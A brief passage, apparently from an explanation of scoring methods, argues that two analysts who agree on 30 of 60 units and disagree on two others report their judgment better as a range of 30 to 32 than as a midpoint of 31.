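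The two analysts can then compare totals using the same weights. If both now mark 30 units as fully met and still disagree about two others, a range of 30 to 32 out of 60 reflects their judgments more accurately than the midpoint of 31, which neither of them believes.
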